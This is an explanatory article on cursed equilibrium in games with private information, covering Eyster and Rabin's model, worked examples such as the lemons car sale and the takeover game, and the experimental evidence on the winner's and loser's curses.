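# Cursed Equilibrium in Games with Common Values and Asymmetric Information

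## What mistake does cursed equilibrium describe?

Cursed equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, a rule for predicting what people will do when each person's result depends on everyone's choices. It applies to games in which some players know things that others do not. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed it in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) to model people who correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

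Eyster and Rabin's first example is the sale of a used car at a fixed price of $1,000. The car is either a lemon, worth nothing to either side, or a peach, which the seller values at $2,000 and the buyer at $3,000. The seller knows which it is, but the buyer knows only that the two are equally likely. Both announce simultaneously whether they want to trade, and the sale happens only if both say yes.

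The seller accepts $1,000 for a lemon, which is worthless, but not for a peach, which is worth $2,000 to the seller. A rational buyer refuses to trade because the seller will sell only a lemon. A buyer who agreed would lose $1,000 half the time and end up with no deal the other half, for an average loss of $500. The purchase looks attractive if the buyer overlooks the seller's choice and values the car as if it were picked at random, because such a car is worth $1,500 to the buyer on average, $500 more than the price.

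A cursed buyer only partly sees this. Eyster and Rabin measure how much the buyer misses with a number between 0 and 1, written χ (the Greek letter chi), which they call the degree of cursedness. The buyer gives probability χ to the idea that the seller says yes half the time *whatever the car is like*, and probability 1 − χ to the truth, that only lemon owners say yes. If the first idea were right, a car on offer would be a peach half the time. If the second is right, it never is. So the buyer thinks that a car on offer is a peach with probability

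(1 − χ) · 0 + χ · ½ = χ/2,

and values it at χ/2 times $3,000, or 1,500χ dollars. That exceeds the price when χ is above 2/3.

| χ | Chance the buyer gives to a peach, if the seller says yes | What the buyer thinks the car is worth | Buys at $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | No |
| 0.5 | 25% | $750 | No |
| 0.8 | 40% | $1,200 | Yes |
| 1 | 50% | $1,500 | Yes |

The car that arrives is worth $0 in every row. The buyer with χ at 0.8 expects to gain $200 on each completed deal but loses $1,000. The buyer with χ at 0.5 also misjudges the car, but the price is high enough that this buyer refuses, so the error does no harm. At $600, this buyer would take the lemon too. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a buyer has understood the situation.

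### Types, equilibrium and common values

Game theorists call a player's private information the player's *type*. The seller in the example has two possible types, lemon owner and peach owner, and the buyer, who has no private information, has only one. The even odds are the *common prior*, the probabilities that both players attach to the types before either learns any private information. Eyster and Rabin assume that these probabilities are correct, so even a cursed buyer knows that half of all cars are lemons.

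The standard prediction for such a game is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each type of each player does the best it can, given correct beliefs about what every type of the other players does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), credits the idea to papers John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968. In the car game, no Bayesian Nash equilibrium involves trade. If the buyer said yes with positive probability, lemon owners would strictly gain by saying yes and peach owners would strictly lose, so only lemon owners would say yes. A buyer who correctly believed this would want to say no.

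The buyer's problem is *adverse selection*, in which one side agrees to a deal mainly when its private information makes the deal bad for the other. Eyster and Rabin adapted their example from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof supposed that the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth ¾p to buyers, less than the price. This holds at every price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner. Akerlof saw the same problem in medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still want the policy are increasingly those who are sure they will need it.

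In Akerlof's model, the market collapses because buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer at each price. Eyster and Rabin keep his assumptions about sellers but change those about buyers.

The change matters only when one player's information is relevant to what the outcome is worth to another, a condition called *common values*. The Academy's example is an auction of drilling rights in an unexplored area. Each oil company hires its own experts to run seismic tests, and each would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results, because they are evidence about how much oil is in the ground. With *private values*, players learn nothing about their own payoffs from another player's information.

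A small change to the car game shows why the distinction matters. In this version, the car is always worth $1,500 to the buyer, and the seller privately knows only how attached they are to it. Half of all owners would part with it for nothing, and the other half value it at $2,000. Only the unattached owners sell. A cursed buyer still fails to recognize this, but correctly agrees to buy, as a rational buyer would, because the car is worth $1,500 to the buyer whoever sells it. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that if no player could learn anything about their own payoff from the other players' types, cursed equilibrium and Bayesian Nash equilibrium coincide for every value of χ.

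(Writers on auctions often use "common value" more narrowly, for an item that is worth the same to everyone. The original car game would fail that test, since a peach is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Cursedness needs only the broader condition.)

### How often sellers sell, and which sellers

A cursed buyer correctly predicts how often sellers sell but misjudges which sellers do. Suppose the owners of 100 cars offer 50 for sale, all of them lemons, and keep the other 50. A fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) correctly expects 50 offers but believes that 25 are lemons and 25 are peaches. A buyer with χ = 0.8 also expects 50 offers but believes that 30 are lemons and 20 are peaches.

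A different buyer might believe that most lemon owners never offer their cars for sale, so that only 10 cars in 100 are on offer, all of them lemons. This buyer greatly underestimates how often sellers sell, but still refuses to trade because he understands that any seller who agrees to trade has a lemon.

Experience may therefore fail to correct a cursed buyer. After years of watching sellers' announcements, the buyer would find that about half of them say yes, as expected. Only the condition of the cars after the sale would reveal the error. Eyster and Rabin suggest that something similar happens in auctions, where a newcomer can often look up past bids without learning what the bidders knew or how the winners fared. They offer this explanation cautiously, since they have not checked it in a formal model, and they defend the concept mainly on the grounds that it helps explain data.

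Still, the buyer's belief is a little strange, because the buyer knows what a peach is worth to its owner and could work out from the rules alone that nobody would sell one for $1,000. Eyster and Rabin think the buyer has not thought through how sellers would use what they know. They reject the alternative explanation that the buyer thinks sellers are fools who answer at random. Both explanations predict the same purchase, so the car game alone can't show which is right.

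Overconfidence can also produce trades that should not happen when both sides have private information, because people who overrate their own information tend to discount what others know. But it doesn't explain the mistake of the car buyer, who has no private information to overrate. Eyster and Rabin argue from this that overconfidence is probably the wrong diagnosis more generally, since people also trade too much when only one side has private information. Their argument is persuasive for uninformed buyers but weaker for markets in which everyone has some private information, where people could easily be making both errors.

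The buyer's task is also harder because the buyer has to answer before hearing the seller, and so must imagine the seller saying yes and work out what that would mean. Economists call this *contingent thinking*, which is reasoning about what would be true if an event not yet observed were to happen. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) say that standard theory has players "look before they leap", with voters reasoning as though their own vote will decide the result and bidders as though their own bid will be the highest. In an earlier working-paper version of *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2002) described the error as a pervasive failure of contingent thinking.

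### From the winner's curse to a general model

The idea and its name both come from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed that oil companies had been earning surprisingly little on the offshore drilling leases they won at auction. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) explains the engineers' reasoning. Each company based its bid on its own estimate of the oil. These estimates may be right on average, but a company tends to win when its estimate is the highest, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Winning is therefore bad news about the lease's value, much as the seller's acceptance is bad news about the car's value.

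*Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse* (Holt and Sherman, 2000) uses a simple auction that shows the size of the effect. Two bidders each see a number drawn at random between $0 and about $10, and the prize is worth the average of the two numbers. If you see $6, the prize seems to be worth $5.50, because your rival's number is $5 on average. But if you both follow the same rule and bid more when you see higher numbers, you win only when your rival's number is below $6. It is then $3 on average, so the prize is worth $4.50. A bidder who overlooks this bases their bid on a value that is $1 too high.

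Economists disagree about which results to call the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, allowed the term to mean either that the winner loses money or that the winner earns less than expected. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, apply it to any bidding above the equilibrium level. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use it for the gap between the two estimates of value, even though the bidders they have in mind allow for that gap correctly and so suffer no curse. The strictest definition is the most useful for judging evidence. Under it, the *winner's curse* means that the winner's expected profit is negative, and bidding above the Bayesian Nash level without an expected loss is only *overbidding*. A bidder who neglects what winning reveals can still make money, though less than otherwise.

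The first formal models of the error described its extreme form, in which people draw no inference from winning or from the other side's agreement. John Kagel and Dan Levin modeled this in common-value auctions in 1986, and Charles Holt and Roger Sherman did so in 1994 for a sale between one informed seller and one uninformed bidder. Crawford and Iriberri note that these naive bidders otherwise follow the usual logic of equilibrium. They still weigh the cost of a higher bid against the better chance of winning. Holt and Sherman later recalled that in their 1994 model the naive bid is too low for some parameter values, which they call a "loser's curse".

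Eyster and Rabin extended these models to Bayesian games in general, meaning games in which players have private information, so that the same assumption could cover a juror or a voter as well as a bidder. They also allowed the neglect to be partial. In the car game, the earlier models correspond to χ = 1, a buyer who would pay up to $1,500, while Bayesian Nash equilibrium corresponds to χ = 0, a buyer who would pay nothing. A buyer who would pay up to $900 fits χ = 0.6. Researchers could now estimate how cursed people are from their behavior, instead of having to assume either full understanding or none, and Eyster and Rabin knew of no earlier work that had done so.

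## How is cursed equilibrium defined, and how is one found?

The buyer of the used car gave weight χ to a world in which lemon owners and peach owners behave alike, and weight 1 − χ to the truth. In a cursed equilibrium, as Eyster and Rabin define it, every player has beliefs of this form about the others and takes an action that is best given those beliefs.

The definition applies to *finite Bayesian games*, which have a finite number of players, each with finite lists of possible actions and types. All players start from the same probabilities for the combinations of types, and each player has a payoff for every combination of actions and types. Chance may also determine facts that nobody learns before acting, such as the amount of oil under a tract. A player must have the same available actions whatever their type, which excludes some disclosure games.

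The notation is simplest from the point of view of one player, who has learned that their type is t:

- a is an action this player could take, and x is a combination of actions by all the others.
- s is everything the player does not know, meaning the others' types and any facts that chance has settled.
- p(s | t) is the probability of s, given that the player's own type is t.
- σ(x | s) is the probability that the others really do play x when the unknown facts are s. The function σ (sigma) is their strategy.
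- u(a, x; t, s) is the player's payoff.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses an action a that maximizes

∑ₛ p(s | t) ∑ₓ σ(x | s) u(a, x; t, s).

The inner sum is the expected payoff from a when the unknown facts are s. The outer sum averages this over all possible s.

A cursed player partly replaces σ with the others' *average strategy*, which is how often they play x when one averages over everything the player does not know:

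σ̄(x | t) = ∑ₛ p(s | t) σ(x | s).

In a χ-cursed equilibrium, every type of every player chooses an action that maximizes

∑ₛ p(s | t) ∑ₓ [χ σ̄(x | t) + (1 − χ) σ(x | s)] u(a, x; t, s).

This formula differs from the one for Bayesian Nash equilibrium only in the square bracket. The player acts as if, with probability χ, the others play their average strategy whatever their types, and with probability 1 − χ they play their true strategy. When χ = 0, the two formulas are the same.

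In the car game, lemon owners always say yes and peach owners never do, so the average strategy is to say yes half the time. A buyer with χ = 0.8 thinks that a lemon owner says yes with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and a peach owner with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. The buyer is wrong about each type of owner but correctly believes that owners say yes half the time overall.

This is true in general. Averaging the square bracket over s leaves the first term alone, because it does not depend on s, and turns the second into the average strategy:

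∑ₛ p(s | t) [χ σ̄(x | t) + (1 − χ) σ(x | s)] = χ σ̄(x | t) + (1 − χ) σ̄(x | t) = σ̄(x | t).

So a cursed player always has the right idea of how often the others will do x, for every value of χ.

The average strategy depends on t because a player's own information can be evidence about what the others know. In their working paper, Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with two players who each receive one of two signals about the state of the world. Suppose that states A and B are equally likely, that each signal is right three times in four, and that each player plays the letter on their signal. A player with signal A correctly thinks that the other also has signal A with probability 5/8. If fully cursed, this player believes that the other plays A with probability 5/8 even when the other has signal B, although the other never plays A in that case. A fully cursed player with signal B would put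 the same probability at 3/8. Two types of the same player can therefore have different beliefs about an opponent's strategy, which is impossible in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where everyone is right about it. If the players' types are independent, this difference disappears.

In a cursed equilibrium, a player with several opponents can believe that their actions are correlated without believing that anything they know causes the correlation, a feature Cohen and Li call subtle. Suppose two experts both see whether a ball is red or blue, each equally likely, and both vote for its true color. A fully cursed third voter correctly expects the experts always to agree, but believes their votes are unrelated to the ball's color. In Cohen and Li's variant, *independently cursed equilibrium*, the third voter also treats the experts' votes as independent of each other, and so expects them to disagree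 half the time. The two definitions are the same when there are only two players.

### What a cursed player infers from an action

In an auction, it is often easier to ask which rivals would make a given bid than to ask what each rival would bid. Eyster and Rabin's Lemma 1 turns the definition around to answer that question. Write p̂(s | x, t) for the probability that type t gives to s on the supposition that the others play x. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of s and x together, as the player sees it, divided by the probability of x:

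p̂(s | x, t) = p(s | t) [χ σ̄(x | t) + (1 − χ) σ(x | s)] / σ̄(x | t).

The denominator is the true frequency of x, because the player has that right. Dividing each term by it gives

p̂(s | x, t) = χ p(s | t) + (1 − χ) · p(s | t) σ(x | s) / σ̄(x | t).

The expression after (1 − χ) is what a rational player would believe after x. A cursed belief is a weighted average of that belief and the one the player held before considering x. At χ = 0 the player draws the full inference from x, and at χ = 1 the player draws none. For values in between, the player updates in the right direction but too little.

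Other players' actions therefore can't completely convince a player whose χ is above 0. If the player first gave some possibility a 10 percent chance, then at χ = 0.5 the player still gives it at least a 5 percent chance, whatever the others do.

The harm depends on how misleading the original belief was. Suppose that one car in ten is a lemon, instead of one in two. Peach owners still refuse to sell at $1,000, so every car on offer is still a lemon. A buyer with χ = 0.5 refused to buy when half of all cars were lemons. Now the same buyer thinks a car on offer has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent chance of being a peach, values it at $1,350, and mistakenly buys a lemon.

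### Changing the payoffs instead of the beliefs

Keeping track of false beliefs about every type is laborious. Eyster and Rabin's shortcut is to leave the beliefs correct and change the payoffs.

Start with the part of the player's expected payoff that has weight χ. There the others' actions have nothing to do with s, so for each x the player can simply average the payoff over s:

ū(a, x; t) = ∑ₛ p(s | t) u(a, x; t, s).

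The expected payoff from a is then ∑ₓ σ̄(x | t) ū(a, x; t). Writing out the average strategy in full turns this into

∑ₛ p(s | t) ∑ₓ σ(x | s) ū(a, x; t),

which uses the others' true strategy. The part with weight 1 − χ uses the true strategy already, so the two parts add up to

∑ₛ p(s | t) ∑ₓ σ(x | s) [(1 − χ) u(a, x; t, s) + χ ū(a, x; t)].

This is what a rational player would maximize in a game whose payoff is the expression in square brackets. Eyster and Rabin call that game the *χ-virtual game*. It has the same players, actions, types and probabilities as the original game, and its Bayesian Nash equilibria are the original game's χ-cursed equilibria.

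To find a cursed equilibrium, one first takes each combination of actions and averages each player's payoff over everything that player does not know. One then replaces the true payoff with a weighted average of the two, with weight χ on the averaged payoff and 1 − χ on the true one, and solves the new game for Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

In the original car game, buying a lemon for $1,000 costs the buyer $1,000, and buying a peach gains $2,000. The average over all cars is a gain of $500. The buyer's virtual payoff from a lemon is therefore

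(1 − χ)(−1,000) + χ(500) = −1,000 + 1,500χ.

The seller's payoffs do not change, since the seller already knows the car's quality and the buyer has no private information. Lemon owners still sell and peach owners still refuse. The buyer therefore wants to trade when the virtual payoff from a lemon is positive, which again happens when χ is above 2/3.

The recipe also shows that every finite game has a χ-cursed equilibrium for every χ, which is Eyster and Rabin's Proposition 1. If the original game is finite, so is the virtual game, and every finite Bayesian game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random among several actions.

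They acknowledge that this guarantee has limited use, because most of the games they study allow a continuous range of types and bids. Outside finite games, either a Bayesian Nash equilibrium or a cursed equilibrium can exist without the other. They found such cases only where payoffs jump or sets of actions have missing endpoints, and they suspect that the problem almost never arises in economics. In the working paper, they add without proof that a theorem of Athey's for infinite games carries over to cursed equilibrium, so if players with higher types want to take higher actions whenever their opponents do the same, then for every χ there is a cursed equilibrium in which higher types take higher actions.

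### The entry game

*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) gives a small game in which cursed and rational players choose differently. The paper attaches no story to the game, but suppose the owners of a department store and a café decide at the same time whether to open in a new district. The district is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4, and only the store owner knows which. The store gains 1 in a good district and loses 1 in a bad one, so its owner opens exactly when the district is good.

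The café owner gets 0 by staying out. A café next to a store earns 1 in either kind of district. Without the store, it loses 1 in a good district and 5 in a bad one.

| District | Store | True probability | Café's payoff | Probability in a fully cursed owner's eyes | Virtual payoff at χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Opens | 3/4 | 1 | 9/16 | 1 |
| Good | Does not open | 0 | −1 | 3/16 | −2 |
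| Bad | Opens | 0 | 1 | 3/16 | 1 |
| Bad | Does not open | 1/4 | −5 | 1/16 | −2 |

A rational café owner sees that the store will be missing only when the district is bad. The expected payoff from entering is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so the owner stays out.

A fully cursed owner also knows that the store will be missing a quarter of the time, but assumes that the district will be average when that happens. In an average district, a café without a store loses 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2. The owner therefore expects entry to be worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4 and opens the café, but loses 1/2 on average.

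For a partly cursed owner, the recipe changes the payoff in a bad district without a store to (1 − χ)(−5) + χ(−2) = −5 + 3χ. Entry then seems to be worth

3/4 + 1/4 × (−5 + 3χ) = −1/2 + 3χ/4,

which is positive when χ is above 2/3. (That the car game has the same threshold is a coincidence.)

The mistake depends on the owner correctly forecasting the store owner's behavior. If a fully cursed owner expected the store to open only half the time, entry would seem to be worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2, and the owner would rightly stay out.

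Cohen and Li use the game to show that cursedness does not require assuming equilibrium. The store owner's best choice does not depend on what the café owner does, so the café owner can predict it by reasoning, without any experience of past openings. They also prove that, for any belief about how the others' types behave, correct or not, an action is best for a χ-cursed player exactly when it is best for a rational player with the same belief in the χ-virtual game.

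### Where cursedness makes no difference

Cursed players behave like rational ones when values are private, meaning that, for any given actions, learning the others' types would not change the payoff a player expects. Averaging over those types then leaves each player's expected payoffs the same in the virtual game as in the original, so the two games have the same equilibria (Eyster and Rabin's Proposition 2).

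The condition fails in the oil auction, but it holds if all bidders know exactly what the item is worth to them. To choose a bid, such a bidder needs to know only how often rivals bid each amount, which even a fully cursed bidder knows.

Cursedness also causes no error when all types of each player act alike (*pooling*). Suppose that a peach were worth only $900 to its owner. Both kinds of owner would then sell at $1,000, and a car on offer would be a random car, worth $1,500 to the buyer on average. A fully cursed buyer, who sees no connection between the owner's decision and the car, would be right. When types pool, σ(x | s) is the same for every s, so it equals the average strategy and χ drops out of the formula. A pooling strategy profile that is an equilibrium for one value of χ is therefore an equilibrium for every value (Proposition 3).

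Players will not necessarily pool, though. In the original car game, everyone saying no is an equilibrium at every χ, because neither side can gain by agreeing when the other refuses. But it requires lemon owners to turn down $1,000 for a worthless car because they expect the buyer to refuse anyway. Where one side moves first, Eyster and Rabin rule out such equilibria by applying a standard refinement, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, to the χ-virtual game. It also requires players to respond sensibly to moves that nobody was expected to make.

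With this refinement, pooling can depend on χ after all. In an example from their working paper, the sender is one of two equally likely types, and the receiver does not know which. The sender can stop the game, which gives each player 2, or let the receiver choose. The receiver can then play safe, which gives each player 4, or gamble, which gives the sender 0 and the receiver either 5 or −5, depending on the sender's type.

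Both types of sender stop if they expect the receiver to gamble. Gambling makes sense for a rational receiver only if they are at least 90 percent confident that they face the favorable type. They can hold that belief when they expect no sender to continue, because nothing rules it out. A cursed receiver's belief always keeps some weight on the original even odds, so by Lemma 1 their confidence can't exceed 1 − χ/2, which is below 90 percent when χ is above 1/5. This rules out the outcome in which both types stop and everyone gets 2. Instead, the receiver plays safe, both types continue, and everyone gets 4.

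### Players who are not equally cursed

Eyster and Rabin use a single χ for everyone in their theoretical applications, though much of their data analysis allows it to differ from person to person. In an appendix, they give a general definition in which each player has their own χ, drawn from a probability distribution that may be linked to the players' types. They want to allow for differences in experience, since sellers of an asset may have traded it more often than buyers, and buyers who value a good highly may have bought it more often than other buyers.

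The formula hardly changes. Each player uses their own χ, and the average strategy now averages over the others' χ as well as their types. Eyster and Rabin (2007), in *Notes on Inferential Naivety in Games*, point out that a fixed-point argument shows such equilibria exist.

Players do not need to know how cursed the others are, only how they will act. If half of all car buyers have χ = 0.4 and the other half χ = 0.9, half of them will agree to buy at $1,000. To predict sales, a seller needs to know only this fraction.

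What a measured χ means also depends on how people differ. In their paper on sequential play, Cohen and Li point out that one could model partial cursedness as a population in which a share χ is fully cursed and the rest are rational. In the entry game, no café owner opens if all of them have χ = 0.5, but half open if half are fully cursed and the rest are rational. The average χ is 0.5 in both cases, so the average alone isn't enough to predict how many people will make the mistake.

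### False beliefs, or a failure to connect?

Taken literally, the definition describes false beliefs. A cursed café owner thinks that the store owner might open in a bad district and might stay away from a good one. But the same mathematics can also describe a café owner who has no false beliefs about the store owner. This café owner knows that stores open only in good districts, but doesn't use that knowledge when working out what a café without a store would earn, and imagines an average district instead.

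Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, draw this second reading from their own version of Lemma 1. A cursed belief is a mixture of the original belief and the rationally updated one, so it could belong to someone who understands the others' strategies perfectly but does not fully update on what they do.

Cohen and Li's *Cursed Rationalizability* builds on the same idea. Their example is a bidder in a common-value auction who has a high signal. She understands that her rivals probably have high signals too and will therefore bid high, but she overlooks what those bids imply about the object's value to her. She treats the auction as if it had private values, in which case her reasoning would be correct. On this reading, a partly cursed bidder puts too much weight on her own information and too little on her rivals'.

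The two readings always give the same equilibria. The table for the entry game shows why. False beliefs pair the café's true payoffs with the wrong probabilities:

9/16 × 1 + 3/16 × (−1) + 3/16 × 1 + 1/16 × (−5) = 1/4.

If the player instead fails to connect other players' actions with their private information, the calculation uses the true probabilities and the averaged payoffs, and the expected payoff is again 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4. The derivation of the virtual game shows that the two calculations agree for every action, in every game and at every χ. Experimenters therefore can't tell the two readings apart from choices in a single game and have to change the task.

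The second interpretation makes the mistake less strange, because it is easier to know an obvious fact and fail to use it than to be wrong about it.

Values of χ between 0 and 1 are awkward under either interpretation. To find the best action at χ = 0.5, a player has to work out exactly how the others' actions depend on their information, and then give that dependence only half its weight. Nobody reasons like this, and Cohen and Li say in both papers that the calculation should not be read as describing how the player thinks.

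Miettinen (2009) offers a more natural way to arrive at the same beliefs in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*. In the car game, a buyer with χ = 0.8 might have records of 100 owners' answers, of which only 20 also give the car's condition. The simplest theory that fits the other 80 is that owners answer alike whatever the condition of their car. If the buyer weights the theory drawn from each set by that set's share of the records, the resulting beliefs are exactly those of a χ-cursed buyer.

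Whether people could learn in this way is a separate question. The story requires that the buyer not know which kind of record the present car will end up in. A buyer who knew would apply one theory or the other, and so would be fully cursed on some days and fully rational on the rest.

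## When does cursedness cause bad trades, and when does it prevent good ones?

In the car game the price was fixed, so a cursed buyer could err only by accepting a bad deal. Buyers who name their own price may either pay for something that loses money on average or offer too little and miss profitable purchases.

### The takeover game

Experimenters study this problem with the *takeover game*, which William Samuelson and Max Bazerman designed as a test of Akerlof's model. A buyer wants to acquire a firm whose value to its owners, v, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The owners know v, but the buyer does not. The firm is worth γv to the buyer, and both sides know γ (gamma). If γ is 1.5, the firm is worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to its owners. The buyer makes a single offer, b, which the owners accept or refuse.

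The owners do best to accept any offer above v, so an offer of b succeeds with probability b. The firms that the buyer gets are worth b/2 on average to their owners and γb/2 to the buyer. The buyer's expected profit is therefore

b(γb/2 − b) = b²(γ/2 − 1).

If γ is below 2, every positive offer loses money on average, and a rational buyer offers nothing. If γ is above 2, profit grows with the offer, and a rational buyer offers 1, which is enough to buy any firm.

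A fully cursed buyer also knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b, but expects to get an average firm, worth γ/2, whatever the offer. The expected profit then seems to be b(γ/2 − b), which is highest at b = γ/4. A partly cursed buyer maximizes a weighted average of the two profits:

χ · b(γ/2 − b) + (1 − χ) · b(γb/2 − b).

Collecting the terms in b and b² turns this into

(χγ/2) b − [1 − (1 − χ)γ/2] b²,

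which is highest where its slope is zero, at

b* = χγ / (4 − 2γ(1 − χ)).

Eyster and Rabin derive this offer, which applies when γ is at most 4/(2 − χ). For higher γ, the buyer offers 1.

| χ | Offer when γ = 1.5 | Buyer's true expected profit | Offer when γ = 2.5 | Buyer's true expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.188 | −0.009 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | −0.023 | 0.833 | 0.174 |
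| 1 | 0.375 | −0.035 | 0.625 | 0.098 |

When γ is 1.5, a fully cursed buyer offers 3/8 and expects to make about 0.14, but loses about 0.035 on average. Even a slightly cursed buyer, with χ = 0.2, offers half as much as a fully cursed one.

When γ is 2.5, the fully cursed buyer offers too little. The buyer offers 0.625 and so fails to buy the most valuable 37.5 percent of firms, although each would have been worth buying at a price of 1.

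A higher offer makes a purchase more likely and attracts better firms. Both errors arise because a cursed buyer underestimates the second effect. When γ is below 2, the buyer underestimates how poor the firms attracted by a low offer are, and so makes a positive offer when the best offer is zero. When γ is above 2, the buyer sees too little reason to raise the offer. The derivative of b* with respect to χ has the same sign as 4 − 2γ, so more cursedness raises the offer when γ is below 2 and lowers it when γ is above 2. At exactly 2, every offer breaks even, and a buyer with any χ above 0 offers 1/2.

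The formula has one rather implausible consequence. When γ is 0.8, both sides know the firm is always worth less to the buyer than to its owners. A fully cursed buyer still offers 0.2, because an average firm would be worth 0.4 to them and 0.2 seems a low price. Eyster and Rabin knew of no evidence on this case. They thought such a mistake possible but somewhat unlikely, and counted the prediction as a limitation of their approach.

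### What buyers offered in the laboratory

In *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1985), Samuelson and Bazerman set γ at 1.5. Most of their subjects offered between 0.5 and 0.75, which loses between 0.06 and 0.14 on average. These offers are far above the rational offer of 0 and well above the 0.375 that full cursedness predicts. An average firm is worth 0.5 to its owners and 0.75 to the buyer, so subjects may have been looking for a price that would suit both sides if the firm were average. They may not have considered, as a fully cursed buyer does, whether a lower offer would be worth the greater risk of refusal.

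Experience hardly helped. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, in *An Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse* (1991), had subjects play 20 rounds and told them their profit after each one. The average offer fell only from 0.57 to 0.55. Noisy feedback may be part of the reason. A buyer who offers b profits when 1.5v is above b, or v is above two-thirds of b. The firms that sell at b have values spread evenly between 0 and b, so one purchase in three is profitable at any price. Someone who offered 0.57 in all 20 rounds would make about 11 purchases and profit from three or four.

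These experiments can't show whether subjects neglected what acceptance reveals or simply liked to buy firms. Holt and Sherman's 1994 experiment can, because they included a case in which cursed buyers should offer too little. They kept γ at 1.5, had a computer play the seller, and changed the range of values. If values run from X to X + R, the worst firm is worth X to its owners and 1.5X to the buyer, so there is now a profit to be made. The buyer's true expected profit is

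(b − X)/R × (3X − b)/4,

which is highest at b = 2X. A fully cursed buyer instead maximizes (b − X)/R × (1.5X + 0.75R − b), and so offers 1.25X + 0.375R. Widening the range raises this offer and leaves the rational one where it was. Holt and Sherman could therefore choose ranges that put the cursed offer above the rational offer, below it, or level with it.

| Firm's value to its owners | Rational offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer observed | Middle of the range |
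|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | $3.78 | $3.75 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | $0.74 | $0.75 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.03 | $2.00 |

The second row shows the *loser's curse*. A buyer should offer $1.00, which guarantees getting the firm, but subjects offered 74 cents on average and so missed about half of the firms. People who simply enjoyed buying would have offered too much in all three treatments, but subjects offered too much in one, too little in another and about the right amount in the third, as cursedness predicts for each.

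The offers also deviated from the rational offer by more than the theory allows. In both treatments where cursedness matters, the average offer was 39 percent further from the rational offer than the fully cursed offer is, so no χ between 0 and 1 fits. Eyster and Rabin concede that their model misses some aspect of behavior here. Cohen and Li recalculated the predictions for offers in whole cents, without assuming equilibrium, and got ranges of $3.42 to $3.70 and $0.76 to $0.86. Both observed averages fall just outside these ranges.

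A cruder rule, offering what an average firm is worth to its owners, fits better. In all three treatments the average offer was within three cents of that amount, which is the middle of the range. Buyers following this rule would ignore what acceptance reveals, as cursed buyers do, but they would not weigh price against the chance of acceptance. Random offers across the range would also have the same average. The experiment is good evidence that buyers neglect selection, but much weaker evidence that they otherwise calculate as the model assumes.

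Holt and Sherman called the first treatment a winner's curse, but by the strict definition it was only overbidding. A buyer who offers $3.78 still expects to make 9 cents, compared with 12.5 cents at the rational offer. Only offers above $4.50 lose money on average.

Some subjects do take selection into account. *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) compares games in which one of two players has private information with games in which neither does. In some of the games, the informed player's choice was bad news for the other player (adverse selection), and in others it was good news (*advantageous selection*). Behavior differed starkly between the informed and uninformed versions, whereas fully cursed subjects would have behaved the same in both. Subjects responded more to adverse than to advantageous selection, and Ali and colleagues linked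 this difference to learning by varying the feedback. Feedback could easily have such an effect, because people usually see the loss when they accept a bad deal but may never find out what they missed when they turn down a good one.

### Bets between informed traders

Each side may also know something that the other does not. Eyster and Rabin give an example with three equally likely states of the world, 1, 2 and 3. Call the two traders Anna and Ben. Anna can tell whether the state is 1, but can't tell 2 from 3. Ben can tell whether it is 3, but can't tell 1 from 2. Someone proposes a bet, which takes place only if both agree to it after learning what they can:

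| State | What Anna knows | What Ben knows | Payment if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is 1 | It is 1 or 2 | Anna pays Ben $1 |
| 2 | It is 2 or 3 | It is 1 or 2 | Anna pays Ben ε dollars |
| 3 | It is 2 or 3 | It is 3 | Ben pays Anna $1 |

Here ε is a positive amount. Anna refuses in state 1, and Ben refuses in state 3. Ben agrees in states 1 and 2 because he would win in either. If Anna agrees when the state is 2 or 3, the bet therefore takes place only in state 2, where she loses ε. A rational Anna sees this and refuses.

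A cursed Anna knows that Ben will agree half the time when she can't tell 2 from 3, but she only partly connects his agreement with the state. By Lemma 1, she thinks that if he agrees, the state is 3 with probability χ/2. The bet then seems to be worth

χ/2 − (1 − χ/2)ε,

which is positive when ε is below χ/(2 − χ). With χ at 0.5, she accepts if ε is less than about 33 cents. If she is fully cursed, she accepts anything below a dollar. She never collects the dollar that tempts her, because Ben refuses in the only state in which he would have to pay it.

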